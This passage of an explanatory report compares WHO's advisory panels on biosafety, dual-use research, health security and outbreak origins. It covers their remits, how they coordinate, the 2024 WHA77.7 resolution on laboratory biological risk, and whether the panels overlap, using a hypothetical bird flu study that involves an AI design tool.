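TAG-B has the most in common with TAG-RULS DUR. TAG-B replaced the Biosafety Advisory Group, which had advised WHO for decades. EBSA's *Call for the Technical Advisory Group for Biosafety* (2022), a notice on the European Biosafety Association's website, lists more transparency and a better geographical balance among the aims of the change. In its call for members, reprinted by the US security news site HSToday, WHO sought people who knew about containment facilities, protective equipment, decontamination and the transport of infectious samples.

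According to WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on Biosafety (TAG-B)*, the panel advises on both biosafety and laboratory biosecurity. Both are pillars of the 2022 Framework, so nearly everything TAG-B works on also falls within the remit of TAG-RULS DUR. The remit of TAG-RULS DUR is wider, because TAG-B's published functions do not mention dual-use research or cover what funders should support or journals should publish.

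HSI-TAG covers work that involves both public health and the security services. It grew out of a project that WHO began in 2018, partly to prepare for deliberate outbreaks. In its 2025 call for members, WHO asked for experts in bioterrorism, law enforcement and the chain of custody (the record of who has handled evidence). The group also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. Both HSI-TAG and TAG-RULS DUR are concerned with misuse, but TAG-RULS DUR focuses mainly on preventing it at the research stage, and HSI-TAG mainly on being ready for an attack.

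SAGO works on outbreaks whose source is unknown. WHO's Director-General created it after Member States asked WHO in 2020 to help find the source of the virus that causes COVID-19. Under WHO's *Terms of Reference for the Scientific Advisory Group* (2021), it evaluates the evidence on that virus and advises on how to investigate new pathogens. SAGO and its secretariat describe the resulting method in *A WHO global framework to guide investigations into origins* (2025).

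SAGO needs some of the same knowledge as TAG-B because a laboratory accident is one possible origin of an outbreak. Its members may come from biosafety and biosecurity, among other fields. The South China Morning Post reported in 2021 that WHO had proposed 26 members and then reopened applications for three days to attract more people from fields including these two.

The remits of the other two panels are less closely related. The Science Council advises the Director-General on scientific priorities, including how to reduce the risks of new technology. WHO's *Science Council* listed 10 members, and WHO renewed the Council with 21 in August 2026 (Winn, 2026, *WHO appoints 21 leading scientists to its Science Council*). The Council chose genomics, the study of whole sets of genes, for its first report, which led WHO to set up TAG-G.

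TAG-G deals with access to genomics, not its misuse. According to WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on Genomics (TAG-G)*, the group is to be replaced by a larger panel that also covers precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the individual patient.

### Science staff and emergencies staff

Two parts of WHO's staff run most of these panels. The Science Division, which works on research, health standards and the use of evidence in policy, supports the Science Council. Before the 2025 reorganization, it also included the unit that TAG-RULS DUR advises. The Health Emergencies Programme prepares for and responds to outbreaks. TAG-B's support unit is in a department for epidemic and pandemic preparedness, and HSI-TAG sends a yearly report to the programme's head of preparedness. SAGO is an exception because it sends its reports to the Director-General.

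This split is practical because overseeing dual-use research means working with scientists, funders and editors, whom the Science Division was already consulting in 2020. Containment and emergency planning depend more on laboratory managers and health ministries.

But a laboratory has to deal with all of these risks together. WHO updated its laboratory biosecurity guidance in 2024. *WHO updates laboratory biosecurity guidance*, an article in the medical laboratory trade magazine MLO, describes the guidance's emphasis on an institutional biosafety committee with national oversight. The 2022 Framework calls for similar oversight, so in many places the same few people will have to apply both documents.

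### How one study would fit

Suppose a university laboratory wants to alter a bird flu virus to learn which changes would help it spread between mammals, and plans to use an AI tool to suggest the changes. WHO has not published a rule for dividing such a case among its panels, so the allocation here is based on an interpretation of their mandates.

TAG-B deals with containment and could advise WHO on what kind of facility such work needs, what staff should wear and how they should treat waste.

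TAG-RULS DUR covers dual-use oversight. The main issues would be whether the expected knowledge justifies the risk, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and how much of the method to publish. These issues would remain even in a perfectly sealed laboratory.

If someone later stole the virus or used the published method to make it, and then released it, the response would fall within HSI-TAG's remit. The panel could, for example, advise WHO on how health agencies should work with the police. If people near the laboratory fell ill and nobody knew why, the search for the source would be a matter for SAGO. It could advise on which animals, patients and laboratory records to study first.

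The university, its funder and the national authorities would rule on the study, rather than any of these panels. Each panel advises WHO, and the terms for both HSI-TAG and SAGO give WHO "full control" over any decision that follows. The panels might not hear of the study, because their published functions do not include reviewing individual research proposals.

The AI tool is harder to place, but TAG-RULS DUR is the best fit because its remit includes technologies related to the life sciences and WHO named AI among the relevant disciplines when it recruited members. TAG-B also has experts on new technology, but containment equipment cannot stop someone from copying a computer file that lists dangerous mutations.

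The Science Council could raise the subject with the Director-General. When WHO renewed the Council, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus mentioned AI, gene editing and synthetic biology as fast-moving fields, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM). One of the Council's reports covered the responsible use of digital technologies in health, but its stated aims do not include preventing the misuse of biology. None of the six panels has the specific task of assessing AI tools for biological design or advising the companies that make them. It is unclear whether any WHO panel on AI for health has a biosecurity remit.

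### How the panels coordinate

The published member lists of TAG-RULS DUR and TAG-B have one person in common, Stuart Blacksell, who leads a research group on biorisk in Thailand. In April 2026 WHO proposed him for SAGO's second term, along with Maxwell Otim Onapa of TAG-RULS DUR and Katharina Summermatter of TAG-B. WHO named them in its *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026) and invited public comments before any appointment.

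People who sit on two panels can notice when both are working on the same problem, but they may not be free to say so. SAGO's members must keep its deliberations strictly confidential and may use its documents only for SAGO's work. Neither they nor HSI-TAG's members may speak for their panel to outsiders. WHO staff are better placed to pass information between panels, though they often work in different departments.

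Panels can also exchange views without becoming responsible for each other's recommendations. The rules of HSI-TAG and SAGO allow WHO to invite observers to open sessions, where they can present their views if the chair asks them to. The members then agree on their advice in closed session, with only essential WHO staff present.

At HSI-TAG's annual meeting in Geneva on 9–10 July 2024, its members met representatives of INTERPOL, the UN's disarmament office and "relevant WHO advisory groups" to discuss how to prepare for deliberate attacks. WHO's overview of the meeting does not name the advisory groups. TAG-RULS DUR is a likely candidate because it deals with misuse and had met two weeks earlier, but this is a guess.

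Panels may coordinate more closely when WHO asks several of them about the same draft, and they can still remove contradictions at that stage. MLO reports that WHO consulted its technical advisory groups on the 2024 biosecurity guidance.

### The 2024 resolution

On 25 January 2024, the day after TAG-RULS DUR first met, WHO's Executive Board recommended a resolution on laboratory biological risk management to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all Member States. The Assembly endorsed a resolution on the subject, now known as WHA77.7, on 31 May, according to the International Federation of Biosafety Associations (IFBA).

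The Board's text is in WHO's *Extracts from document EB154/2024/REC/1* (2024). It contains seven requests to the Director-General:

- give countries that ask for it technical help and guidance on managing biological risks, including on the responsible use of science
- help countries develop and carry out national strategies for laboratory biosafety and biosecurity
- update WHO's guidance and convene discussions on common baselines for assessing facilities and reporting incidents
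- monitor new tools, technologies and standards, and report on them to the Assembly
- work with other organizations, including WHO's collaborating centres
- keep discussions going among Member States and others on further proposals
- report on progress in 2026, 2028 and 2030

The text does not name any advisory panel, so WHO can choose whom to consult. TAG-B is the obvious choice for most of the work because the Board defined laboratory biological risk management as biosafety and biosecurity, leaving out the Framework's third pillar, the oversight of dual-use research. The case for consulting TAG-RULS DUR is clearer for the first request, which mentions responsible use.

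The request about incident reporting could involve either panel. It resembles advising on a reporting mechanism, the one function that TAG-RULS DUR may perform only if WHO asks. The resolution gives WHO a reason to ask, but the incidents would happen inside laboratories, where TAG-B has more expertise.

The budget suggests that the emergencies staff would lead the work. WHO's *Financial and administrative implications for the Secretariat of decisions proposed for adoption* (2024) lists it under emergency preparedness, at an estimated cost of $33.59 million between 2024 and 2030. WHO needed $9.17 million of this for 2024–2025 but had $1.49 million available. It was discussing a further $9.8 million over four years with one donor. These estimates predate WHO's 2025 budget cuts, which probably made the gap harder to close.

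Regional offices have begun their own follow-up. In September 2025, the regional committee for the Eastern Mediterranean received a draft resolution, WHO's *Strengthening national laboratory biosafety and biosecurity policies and frameworks* (2025), which cites WHA77.7.

### Whether the panels duplicate each other

There is some evidence of duplication between WHO's advisory groups. WHO sought experts in synthetic biology, biosafety, biosecurity, foresight, disinformation and international law for both HSI-TAG and TAG-RULS DUR. In 2024 it also called for experts for a separate panel on laboratory services in emergencies.

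WHO's *Terms of Reference for the Technical Advisory Group on Health Security Interface* (2024) gives as one of the reasons for HSI-TAG that "no similar or closely related advisory group" exists in its field. This is reasonable if the field is cooperation between health and security agencies, but less convincing if it is biosecurity, since TAG-B and TAG-RULS DUR both existed when WHO revised those terms in June 2024.

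WHO's terms also overlap. The Board's text takes its definition of "high-consequence research" from the biosecurity guidance that WHO was then finalizing. The term covers biomedical research that could bring benefits but that someone could also misuse to cause significant harm, which is very close to what the 2022 Framework calls dual-use research of concern. A biosafety committee that reads both documents has to work out whether an experiment can meet one definition but not the other.

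The argument for separate panels is that each needs different expertise. An engineer who can design a safe laboratory may know little about police evidence, and a specialist in animal viruses may never have reviewed a grant application. TAG-B and TAG-RULS DUR have only one member in common, which supports this argument. A single panel of 20 would have just a few experts on each subject. Merging would also save little money, at least for HSI-TAG and SAGO, whose members are paid only their travel costs.

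The argument about expertise is convincing for HSI-TAG and SAGO, whose main work concerns attacks and outbreaks. It is weaker for TAG-B and TAG-RULS DUR, whose advice on laboratory biosecurity reaches many of the same institutions. Even these two would not need to merge, because WHO could have both review each new piece of biosecurity guidance and agree on a single definition of the research that needs extra scrutiny.
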